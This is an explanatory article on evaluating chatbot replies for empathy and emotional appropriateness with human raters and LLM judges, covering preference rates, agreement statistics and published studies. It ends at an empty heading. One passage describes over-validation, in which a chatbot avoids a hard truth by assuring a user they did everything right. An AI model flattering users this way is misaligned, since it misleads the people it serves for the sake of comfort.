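# Using human raters to judge the emotional appropriateness of chatbot replies: what ratings and preference rates can and cannot establish

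## What a rater study of chatbot replies does

In a rater study of chatbot replies, people read a chatbot's replies to someone and either score each one or choose the better of two. Researchers and companies use such studies to judge emotional appropriateness, which means how well the kind and amount of emotion in a reply fit the person's situation and what they want from the exchange. Many studies ask instead about perceived empathy, which is how empathic a reply seems to the rater, regardless of what produced it. A reply can seem very empathic and still be too emotional for someone who only wanted to know whether a swallowed toothpick will hurt them.

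Raters are the people who judge the replies. They are usually third-party raters, who read an exchange they took no part in. The recipient is the person who sought support and received the reply.

Companies rely on such judgments when they describe their products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT answers people in distress, and cut the replies that fell short of its desired behavior by 65–80%. This figure depends on someone's judgment of which replies fall short.

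### One message and two replies

In an invented example, someone writes to a chatbot: "My dog died on Sunday. I had him for eleven years. I've missed three days of work and I haven't told my manager why. I feel like I should be over it by now."

Reply A: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Losing someone you love is one of the hardest things anyone can go through, and whatever you are feeling right now is completely valid. Please be gentle with yourself and take all the time you need. Grief has no timetable, and everyone heals in their own way. Remember that you are not alone, and I am here whenever you want to talk."

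Reply B: "You came home to the same dog for eleven years, so it makes sense that you still miss him after three days. Your manager only needs one line: 'My dog died on Sunday and I need the rest of the week.'"

Reply A is warm and would suit almost any bereavement, since nothing in it depends on the dog or the job. Reply B is shorter, 41 words to A's 68, and most of it would make sense only to this user. It isn't obvious which is more appropriate. If the user wanted company in their grief, they may find B brisk, and they didn't ask for its advice about the manager. But a user who has been dreading the call to work may find nothing useful in A.

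### Why people do the judging

Software can score both replies instantly, but the scores do not show which one suits this person. The older automatic measures compare a reply with a reference reply, usually one that a human wrote. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares meaning more loosely. Suppose the reference here were "I'm so sorry for your loss. What was he like?" Reply A would get credit for opening with the same six words. Reply B would score badly because it shares almost no words with the reference, however the person would have felt on reading it. According to *E-THER* (2025), a paper on a dataset for empathic AI, such scores often have almost no correlation with human assessments of conversation.

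Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, used automatic metrics and human raters to test a system that steers a language model toward a suitable emotional stance. Among eight systems built on the same model, theirs scored best on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Twenty annotators then compared its replies with those of the other seven, without knowing which system wrote which. They judged that the new system's reply better matched the speaker's emotional state in 56.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 47.5% to 64.1%, so an even split remains possible.

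The opposite mismatch also appeared in the same study. An automatic check for stock phrases and very short replies flagged 41.9% of the new system's replies as generic, compared with 2.3% of the unmodified model's. Yet annotators judged the new system's replies more specific to the conversation in 75.9% of decided comparisons. A short, formulaic reply can still address the right point, and a phrase-matching rule cannot detect when it does.

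Measures built to assess empathy do better, but not well enough to replace human raters. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them against people's choices between two replies. The measures matched the person's choice in 68.5% to 75.5% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

A language model can also stand in for the rater, as an LLM judge, and here the evidence is stronger. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts, crowdworkers and three language models the same questions about 200 conversations. The model they examined most closely, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and better than the crowdworkers did. This supports using LLM judges on tasks where someone has checked them, though the check in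 this study consisted of comparing the model with people.

Experts are also third parties, and agreeing with them is different from agreeing with the person who received the reply. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.19) with the empathy ratings that support seekers themselves gave in 65 conversations. Most of the seekers' ratings were near the top of the scale, so there was little variation for the judge's scores to match.

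Human raters also need checking. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) altered the internal activity of three language models to make their replies more empathic. An automated score of emotional warmth rose, clearly in one model and less clearly in the others. To find out whether readers would notice, Jisun asked six volunteers to compare replies, including pairs in which the researcher already knew which reply was warmer. The volunteers picked the warmer reply in those pairs 23 times out of 42, close to chance, so their judgments of the altered replies are weak evidence. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a trial of exercise-coaching chatbots, some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathic. The researchers were unsure whether their design had failed or some people are less sensitive to the difference.

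### From messages to a conclusion

Researchers first gather messages for the chatbot to answer, by taking them from a forum or an existing collection or by writing them. The choice of messages limits what the study can conclude. For example, a study that uses fifty messages about the death of a pet can't support claims about replies to messages about divorce.

Next the researchers put each message to the chatbots and save the replies. Companies change their chatbots often, so readers need to know the model's name and version, the exact prompt, the date, and whether each message went into a fresh session. According to the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), at least 137 studies of chatbot health advice came out within a year of ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 40% gave key details such as the date or the number of prompts. To fix this, the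 guideline provides a 39-point checklist, which also covers the evaluators and the sample size.

Then the researchers choose raters. For the dog message these could be counselors, crowdworkers or people who have lost a pet. As a precaution, the researchers usually hide which system wrote each reply and shuffle the order.

Raters answer in one of two main forms. A rating is the score a rater gives to one reply on a rating scale, a fixed set of ordered answers such as 1 to 5. In a forced choice, the rater must pick the better of two replies and cannot declare a tie. The result can depend on what raters are asked to judge. On one of the questionnaires that Kumar and colleagues compared, unsolicited advice counts as a fault, while on another, raters score how much practical support the reply gave. Reply B's line about the manager would lower its score on the first and raise it on the second.

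A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which raters chose one system's reply, calculated with a stated rule for ties. If 100 raters must choose and 60 choose Reply B, its preference rate is 60%. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. When a study allows ties, the rule for counting them can change the rate considerably. In the EmoStance comparison on emotional fit, the new system won 75 judgments and lost 59, and 26 had no winner. Jin and colleagues excluded those 26 and got 56.0%. With all 160 judgments included, the rate is 47%.

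Ratings give an average for each system and a gap between the averages. If Reply B averages 3.9 and Reply A averages 3.5, the gap of 0.4 means more when nearly all scores fall between 3 and 4 than when they run from 1 to 5. An effect size makes the gap comparable across studies, commonly by dividing it by a measure of how widely the scores vary. A preference rate does not show how large a difference raters saw, since 60 raters out of 100 might choose B because it seems far better to them or only slightly better.

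An average can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give Reply A a 5 and the other half give it a 1, its average is 3, though no rater gave it a 3. Inter-rater reliability measures how far raters agree, either beyond what chance would produce or relative to the differences between the replies. It varies with the question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues typically reached 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experiences.

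The last step is drawing a conclusion, where the main hazard is a confound, a feature that varies with the one under study and could explain the result. Suppose raters prefer Reply A, which is warmer and longer than the other reply and gives no advice about work. Any of these differences could explain the preference, so the researchers cannot conclude from this pair alone that people like warmth. Even a thousand pairs cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of length if the warmer reply is always longer. Fluency (how grammatical, clear and easy to read a reply is) can mislead in the same way.

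### ChatGPT against physicians, 2023

The best-known study of this kind is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), published in JAMA Internal Medicine. It tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, about three weeks after the chatbot's public release, so it is out of date as a test of the technology.

The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and moderators verify the credentials of the professionals who answer. Each exchange included a physician's reply. On December 22 and 23, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the reply. They removed phrases that would reveal the chatbot, such as a statement that it was an AI, then shuffled the order of the two replies and labeled them 1 and 2.

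Five clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, rated the replies. Three of them evaluated each question, for a total of 585 evaluations. They read the question and both replies, said which reply was better, and then scored each reply from 1 to 5, first for the quality of its information and then for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The researchers averaged the three scores for each reply.

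The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, or about 460. Its replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. Of the 195 replies from each source, 88 of the chatbot's (45.1%) and 9 of the physicians' (4.6%) averaged 4 ("empathetic") or higher, a ratio of 9.8 to 1. This ratio depends heavily on the threshold. At 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares are 85.1% and 19.5%, a ratio of a little over 4 to 1. The chatbot leads at both thresholds, but the 9.8 ratio does not mean its replies were ten times as empathetic, and more than half of them averaged below 4.

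The chatbot's replies had a mean length of 211 words and the physicians' 52, though Quartz gives the physicians' figure as a median. Length is one possible explanation of the scores, since the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0% against the longest quarter of the physicians' replies.

The paper's examples give some idea of what the clinicians were rewarding. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician answered in three sentences, saying that it sounded as if they would be fine, that they should flush the eye, and that they could call Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry, explained how to rinse the eye and when to get help, and addressed blindness only at the end. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy, compared with 2.33 for the physician's. A rater thinking about what this person wanted might have given the physician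 some credit for offering reassurance in the first line. In another case, about a blow to the head, all three again preferred ChatGPT's reply, although they had scored the physician's list of warning signs slightly higher for quality.

The study asked clinicians who weren't part of the exchanges to rate single answers to medical questions for empathy and information quality, and to say which answers they preferred overall. Quartz described in 2026 how some readers took the study as proof that AI might be better than therapists at the emotional core of their work. The study has no data on that, since no exchange went beyond one reply and no patient rated anything.

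In later studies, the chatbot has mostly scored higher too. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 65 of the original questions, with the original replies, to 1,454 online participants who imagined themselves as the patient. They rated the chatbot higher on empathy, 3.25 to 2.60, but the gap was less than half the size of the one in the original study. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, including the 2023 one, and found that the chatbot scored higher on empathy in five of six direct comparisons. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, raters judged physician-tagged Reddit replies worse than those of two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on nearly every point, including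 empathy.

This agreement has some value, but many of the studies share a weakness in how they measured empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reports that all but one of the studies it reviewed used an unvalidated or custom measure, and that eight relied on a single question scored 1 to 5, much like the 2023 question. Ayers and colleagues had warned that nobody had validated their question, that being co-authors could have biased the raters, and that patients might judge differently.

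The design leaves other questions open. "Empathy or bedside manner" may be one quality or two, and a clinician who found both replies equally good still had to choose one. All 585 evaluations came from the same five people, and the averages don't show how closely they agreed about any given reply. No one asked the 195 people who had posted the questions whether either answer helped.

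## Writing questions that raters answer alike

The five clinicians in the 2023 ChatGPT study scored "the empathy or bedside manner provided", and each had to decide what the phrase meant. One might have taken it to mean warmth and another calm reassurance, so they could have given the same reply a 2 and a 4 while noticing the same things in it. Researchers can prevent some of this disagreement by asking about one quality at a time and defining each answer.

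### Four qualities in the two replies about the dog

In studies of chatbot replies, raters usually score empathy, relevance and fluency, and less often emotional appropriateness. Relevance is whether a reply deals with what the person wrote about. A reply can score well on one of these and badly on another.

In the invented example, Reply A offers general condolences to a person whose dog has died, while Reply B mentions the eleven years and supplies a line to send to the manager. Both replies are easy to read and free of errors, so raters should score them about equally for fluency. Both are relevant, though only B deals with the missed days of work. Many raters would probably find A more empathic, because it opens with an apology and calls the person's feelings valid. Emotional appropriateness is harder to judge, because it depends on what this person wanted.

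Raters can sometimes judge empathy separately from comprehensibility. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) varied whether readers thought a human, an AI or a human using AI had written the advice. Readers rated the "human" advice as more empathic, but the label made no difference to how comprehensible they found it.

### Appropriateness as a match

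A reply can be too emotional, though it can hardly be too easy to read. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, who studies empathic communication, gives the example of a chatbot that avoids a hard truth by assuring someone that they did everything right. Groh calls this over-validation. A rater who scored only how validating the reply was would give it the highest score, since how warm a reply sounds is separate from whether it soothes, reframes or endorses.

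Emotional appropriateness is therefore a match between what the person wants and what the reply gives. Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose a formula for it:

Appropriateness = 10 − |demand − α × supply|

Demand is how much empathy the user's message calls for, and supply is how much the reply offers. Juan and colleagues would estimate both from three features of the text: emotional language, attention to the other person's point of view, and specific details. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not which side is larger. The factor α, which is below 1, reduces the chatbot's supply because people tend to rate chatbots as less empathic than humans even when the wording is comparable.

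Suppose a message has a demand of 6, and α is 0.8. A reply with a supply of 7.5 scores 10, since 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. Replies with a supply of 5 or 10 both score 8, because the score falls equally for too little empathy and too much. In the paper's own example, a user is worried about their mother's surgery the next day. A reply saying that the situation sounds stressful gives too little empathy, and one that mentions the surgery and the user's anxiety about it comes closer to the right amount.

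The proposal is untested. Juan and colleagues planned to try it on WASSA 2023, a collection of conversations labeled for empathy, but they report no results and give no value for α. A test would also have to deal with three problems. Demand depends on the wording of the message, so someone who writes tersely about something terrible would appear to want little. A single total also can't distinguish kinds of emotion. Reply A might offer a lot of comfort to a person who wanted attention to the details of their week, and the totals could still match. Finally, if both scales stop at 10 and α is 0.8, no chatbot reply to a message with a demand of 10 can score above 8.

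Raters can't record that a reply was too emotional if the rating question uses a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

### The wording of four instruments

An instrument is a fixed set of questions with fixed answer options. To compare experts, crowdworkers and language models, Kumar and colleagues use four instruments that differ in what the rater has to judge.

The oldest of these question sets comes from *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 conversations in which one crowdworker described an emotional situation and another responded. Crowdworkers then rated replies from various models from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") on empathy (whether the replies showed understanding of the speaker's feelings), relevance (whether they seemed appropriate to the conversation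 and on-topic) and fluency (whether the rater could understand them and the language seemed accurate).

Two of these three questions each combine two questions. Reply A is on-topic, but a rater might doubt that it is appropriate for someone who is dreading a call to work, and can give only one score for both opinions. The average scores for empathy and relevance were within 0.3 points of each other for all 16 model versions. The better models may have been better at both, or raters may have formed one overall impression and recorded it twice.

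Other researchers kept the word "empathy" but defined it differently. In *EmpHi* (2022), five volunteers judged whether the listener could imagine being in the speaker's situation. In *Emily* (2021), a single evaluator judged whether the system perceived the user's emotional state and then brought about positive emotions. Reply B's remark about coming home to the same dog would earn credit under the *EmpHi* definition, but it is unlikely to cheer anyone up, which the *Emily* definition requires. An empathy score of 4 therefore means something different in each paper.

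The fluency scale in *E-CORE* (2023) is a better model for writing the answers. For its three annotators, a 5 meant human-like, grammatically correct and very easy to understand, a 3 meant a few errors that did not get in the way, and a 1 meant numerous errors and difficulty understanding. They used 2 and 4 when they hesitated between neighboring descriptions. Descriptions like these, often called anchors, make two raters more likely to mean the same thing by a 3.

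*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a framework that the researchers worked with clinical psychologists to adapt from older empathy scales, most of them made for face-to-face therapy. It divides empathy into three things a written reply can do. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences. Explorations ask about feelings and experiences the person has not mentioned. Each can be absent, weak or strong.

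The paper's examples make the grades fairly concrete. In reply to someone about to have an anxiety attack, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation and "This must be terrifying" is a strong one. "What happened?" is a weak exploration, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong. A reply that only gives advice gets zero on everything. Raters also highlighted the words that justified each answer, so a researcher can see what they were responding to.

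If raters score each element 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong, Reply A might get 2 for its emotional reaction, 1 for its general statement that the person's feelings are valid, and 0 for exploration. Reply B might get 1, 2 and 0. Both total 3, so a study that published only the totals would hide the difference that most readers notice first.

The third instrument, which Kumar and colleagues call Perceived Empathy, comes from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024). Raters predict, on a seven-point scale, how much a reply would make the recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. They also score the reply's emotional support, its practical support and the effort that went into writing it. These questions are closer to what matters to the recipient, but a third-party rater can only guess at the answers.

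Lend an Ear, the fourth instrument, has six questions about behavior, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Three are about things a supporter should do (validate emotions, encourage the person to say more, and show understanding by paraphrasing), and three are about things to avoid (giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions). In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used these questions to score 968 people who practiced comforting a language model that played someone in trouble. They added up the three desirable scores and subtracted the other three, so totals could range from −12 to 12. Before any coaching, participants' totals ranged from −11 to 12.

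Using such a total assumes that more validation and more questions are always better. That suits conversations in which the troubled person wants to feel heard, as the language model's instructions in this experiment specified. It suits the person who swallowed a toothpick much less well, because a short answer to their question would earn few points for elaboration or paraphrase. The researchers observe that the same phrasing can validate one person and seem patronizing to another.

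### A questionnaire validated with patients

Clinical researchers usually validate a questionnaire before they rely on it, which means testing whether the answers reflect the quality they want to measure. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers of the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure did this. They reviewed existing measures, interviewed patients from richer and poorer areas, and revised the items in response to their answers. They then tested the measure in consultations with family doctors.

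After seeing a practitioner, patients fill in CARE by rating ten items from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"), including how well the practitioner put them at ease, listened, explained things and made a plan with them. Patients can mark an item "not applicable", and researchers replace up to two such answers with the patient's average on the other items. The four instruments for text, in the form that Kumar and colleagues used, don't have this option, so a rater who thinks a question makes no sense for a reply has to pick a number anyway.

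Bikker and colleagues retested a questionnaire for doctors with 774 patients of 17 nurses to see whether it would also work for nurses. Almost three-quarters of the patients said the items were very important to their visit. Only 5.7% of answers were "not applicable", though the figure was about 20% for the item on making a plan. The researchers had predicted that scores would correlate more strongly with overall satisfaction than with how able patients felt to understand and cope with their illness, because satisfaction should be more closely related to empathy. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.19 respectively. The single question in the ChatGPT study lacked this kind of evidence.

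The ten items also varied together very closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 out of a possible 1. Alpha measures consistency among the questions, but readers sometimes mistake it for agreement among people. Patients rating the same nurse agreed with each other much less closely. Also, 48% of the visits received the maximum score of 50, so the scores do little to distinguish a good nurse from an excellent one.

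Validation does not automatically carry over to a new setting. *Reliability and validity of the Croatian version of Consultation and Relational Empathy* (Hanževački, Jakovina and colleagues, 2015) reports that a translation tested on 568 patients had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77, and that its items did not group together as intended. Moving to chatbots is probably a bigger change than translation. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025), participants used CARE to rate the interviewer who had questioned them, which is close to its original purpose. But a third-party rater with one written reply cannot say whether it put "you" at ease or let "you" tell your story. Researchers who reword those items are writing new questions and need to test them.

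### Measuring how far raters agree

Percent agreement is the simplest statistic. Suppose two raters read 100 replies and answer yes or no to "Does the reply express concern for the person?" Both say yes to 80 replies and no to 5. The first rater alone says yes to 8, and the second alone says yes to 7. They agree on 85% of the replies.

That sounds good, but both raters say yes to nearly everything, and two people who do so will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa takes account of this:

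kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The first rater said yes to 88 replies and the second to 87. If each had said yes that often but at random, both would say yes 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the time, and both would say no 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 78.12%. Observed agreement was 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

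The low figure reflects a real problem. The first rater found 12 replies that showed no concern, and the second agreed about only 5 of them. A study meant to find cold replies can't yet rely on these two raters. The figure is also imprecise because so few replies got a no, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.58.

Kappa depends on the mix of replies as well as on the raters. Suppose the raters again disagree on 15 replies, split 8 and 7, but now both say yes to 45 and both say no to 40. Agreement is still 85%, but kappa rises to 0.70. Readers who see a low kappa in a published study should therefore check how often raters gave each answer before blaming the question. A study should report the full table, or at least percent agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa.

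Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. In the usual squared version, a difference of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9. It is calculated as:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

Imagine two raters who grade 100 replies as absent, weak or strong. Each uses the three grades 50, 35 and 15 times, and they agree on 70 replies. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 regardless of how they disagree on the other 30. Weighted kappa is 0.72 if every disagreement is between adjacent grades, but −0.14 if every disagreement is between absent and strong. Ordinary kappa would not show that the raters in the second case have opposite ideas of what "strong" means.

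Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but many studies use more, and some raters skip replies. Krippendorff's alpha allows for both. It has the same form as kappa, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how to count disagreements to suit the type of scale. For the yes-or-no example, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

The intraclass correlation is common for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies:

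intraclass correlation = variance between replies / total variance

If differences between replies contribute 0.6 to the variance (a measure of spread) in ratings, differences in how generous the raters are contribute 0.2, and everything else contributes 0.4, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.50. Some researchers leave generosity out of the total because a strict rater can still put the replies in the right order. This version measures consistency, and here it would be 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.60. Researchers should report which version they used and whether the figure applies to one rater's score or to the average of several, which is more reliable.

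An ordinary correlation does not show whether one rater scores more generously than another. *E-CORE* reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between its annotators as evidence that the scores are consistent. But if one annotator always scored exactly a point below another, their rank correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score.

Many papers label agreement scores with words, such as "moderate" for a kappa between 0.40 and 0.60. The boundaries between these labels are conventions. Kumar and colleagues call them arbitrary and suggest comparing the agreement within any group of raters to that among experts on the same question.

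### Experts, crowdworkers and language models on 21 questions

To measure how well experts agree, Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of the four collections that go with the instruments. In every conversation, one party described a personal problem and a human tried to help. Three experts, all co-authors, answered the matching instrument's questions about each conversation. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The four instruments have 21 questions in total, so each expert gave 1,050 answers.

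One to eleven crowdworkers judged each conversation, and most of their answers came from the original studies. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

The table gives weighted kappa for twelve of the questions. The experts' figure is the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median answer with the crowd's and with Gemini's.

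| What raters judged | Instrument | Experts with each other | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical support | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring feelings and experiences | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
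| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Making the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Empathy | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
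| Fluency | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less on whether a reply showed understanding. For interpretations, two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but neither reached 0.30 with the third, a split that the median doesn't show. It looks more like one expert read the question differently than like all three were guessing, and a short conversation before the rating began might have settled the difference.

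Training may explain why Sharma and colleagues reported better agreement on EPITOME, an average kappa of 0.69 between pairs of crowdworkers. Each worker practiced on ten examples, discussed the instructions in an hour-long phone call, and completed 20 trial tasks. The researchers checked these tasks and dropped two people. The workers also answered a different form of question. For interpretations, they answered yes or no and then ticked what the reply contained, such as a paraphrase, a guess about the person's feelings or a story about a similar experience, whereas the experts had to choose a grade directly.

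Fluency is surprisingly at the bottom, since grammar ought to be easier to judge than understanding. The reason is probably the same as in the yes-or-no example. People wrote these conversations, and Rashkin and colleagues found that human replies in the same collection averaged 4.68 out of 5 for fluency. When nearly every reply deserves a 4 or a 5, small differences between raters are enough to produce a low kappa. The question may also be poorly worded, but the low kappa doesn't establish that.

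Comparisons between whole instruments need similar caution. The experts' mean weighted kappa was 0.41 for EmpatheticDialogues, 0.46 for EPITOME, 0.55 for Lend an Ear and 0.60 for Perceived Empathy. But each instrument came with its own conversations, whose median length ranged from about 75 words to 385. Nobody tried all 21 questions on the same 50 conversations, so the difference in agreement could come from the conversations rather than the questions.

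Questions with high agreement could still measure much the same thing. Kumar and colleagues used the variance inflation factor to measure how well the experts' scores on the other questions in an instrument predicted their score on a given one. The factor exceeds 10 when the other scores account for more than 90% of the variation in that score. It exceeded 10 for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. A researcher who reports that a chatbot won on "understood", "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" may therefore have one finding rather than four.

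The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker marked it as dismissing emotions, but others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions.

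The preprint gives two medians for agreement between the crowd and the experts, 0.33 in the results and 0.20 in the discussion. The 21 values in its table have a median of 0.33, so that is the better figure to quote. The median was 0.58 for agreement among the experts and 0.60 for agreement between Gemini and the experts. Kumar and colleagues published the study in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026, and its abstract includes neither of the crowd-expert medians.

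The comparison somewhat favored Gemini, because its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication and three examples that the experts had scored, whereas most of the crowdworkers had little or no training. Even so, Gemini's agreement with the experts was only 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, a question that matters for safety. The other two models did no better on it in a supplementary comparison. A researcher who uses an LLM judge therefore needs to check it on each question, because median agreement can be good even when agreement on an important question is poor.

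### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a draft questionnaire contains the item "Did the chatbot respond to the person's emotions appropriately?", with answers from 1 to 5. Before answering, a rater has to work out what the person wanted, whether unwanted advice counts against the reply, and whether a 2 means too cold or too gushing. The researchers could replace it with these questions:

1. What does the person seem to want from a reply? Choose all that apply: comfort, help with what to do, information, cannot tell.
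2. Does the reply mention a specific detail from the person's message? No, or yes (highlight it).
3. Given what the person seems to want, how much emotion does the reply express? Much too little, a little too little, about right, a little too much, or much too much.
4. Does the reply suggest a specific action? No, or yes (highlight it).
5. Did you have to reread any sentence to understand it? No or yes.

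For the dog message, most raters would presumably answer no to the second question for Reply A and yes for Reply B, where they would highlight the mention of eleven years. They might disagree on the third question. A rater who thought the person wanted comfort might say that B expresses slightly too little emotion, while one who ticked "help with what to do" might call it about right. Researchers can trace this disagreement to the raters' answers to the first question.

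Raters would still disagree on the fourth question, because Reply A tells the person to be gentle with themselves and some raters will call that a specific action. A trial with a few raters and perhaps 30 replies should turn up cases like this. The researchers can then add the phrase to the instructions as an example of what doesn't count and repeat the trial with new replies.

For the third question, the researchers should report the share of raters who gave each answer, since answers split between "much too little" and "much too much" could average out to "about right".

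Even if a trial produces a kappa of 0.8, the questions may measure the wrong thing. Raters could agree almost perfectly about whether a reply contains a question mark, but we would learn very little from this about whether the reply suited the person. Raters can also agree because they share a shortcut, such as giving longer replies higher scores.

Training raters has a similar limit, because a group can learn to agree on a reading that others would reject. The crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues trained agreed well with one another, but they marked strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations that Kumar and colleagues sampled, while the experts did so in 20%.

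Experts can also agree with one another but not with the people who received the replies. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the recipients had said how the replies made them feel. On the six questions where Kumar and colleagues could compare the answers, the experts' median weighted kappa was between 0.55 and 0.65 with one another but 0.11 with the recipients. The untrained crowd agreed more with the recipients, at 0.33. Ordinary readers might have a better sense of what helps, or the crowd and the recipients might both just have been generous, since the recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7.

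## Choosing the raters and what to tell them

The person whose dog died knows whether Reply B helped. A grief counselor can't know that, but can judge whether its advice about the manager is sound. When the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues disagreed with the recipients, neither group was necessarily wrong, because they knew different things. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to find out before they recruit raters.

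### What each kind of rater can judge

Clinicians and counselors can judge whether a reply is accurate, handles risk properly and follows good practice, but it is less clear that they are the right people to judge empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians gave more weight to their own emotional experience.

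Lay third-party raters can show how a reply comes across to ordinary readers. They are easy to recruit, and several can read the same reply, so researchers can measure how much they agree. Some studies ask raters to imagine that they wrote the user's message. This may make them think harder about what the user needs, but they are still imagining an experience, such as losing a dog, rather than living through it.

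Recipients can say what a reply did for them. But each conversation usually has only one recipient, so a low score may mean that the reply was poor or that this person gives everything low scores. Recipients often can't tell whether medical advice is correct. They may also feel supported by a reply that endorses a harmful plan, and lay third-party raters can miss the harm too.

An LLM judge can only predict what one of these groups would say. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. For each of 1,000 mental health conversations, the experts and the judges scored ten replies, one from the original dataset and nine from language models. The experts did not know where any reply came from.

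On empathy, the judges ranked the sources of the replies in much the same order as the experts did, with an intraclass correlation for consistency of 0.84 to 0.91. But the judges' scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 4.78, compared with the experts' 3.96. If researchers had GPT-4o score one chatbot and experts score another, the choice of rater would give the first chatbot an advantage of about 0.8 points.

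The agreement on order is also uncertain because each judge ranked only nine sources. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o ran from 0.33 to 0.89. The figures describe averages over 1,000 conversations, so they don't show that a judge can tell which of two replies to one grieving person is better. All four judges are models from 2024 or 2025, and any newer model would need its own check.

### Professionals and lay readers in medical studies

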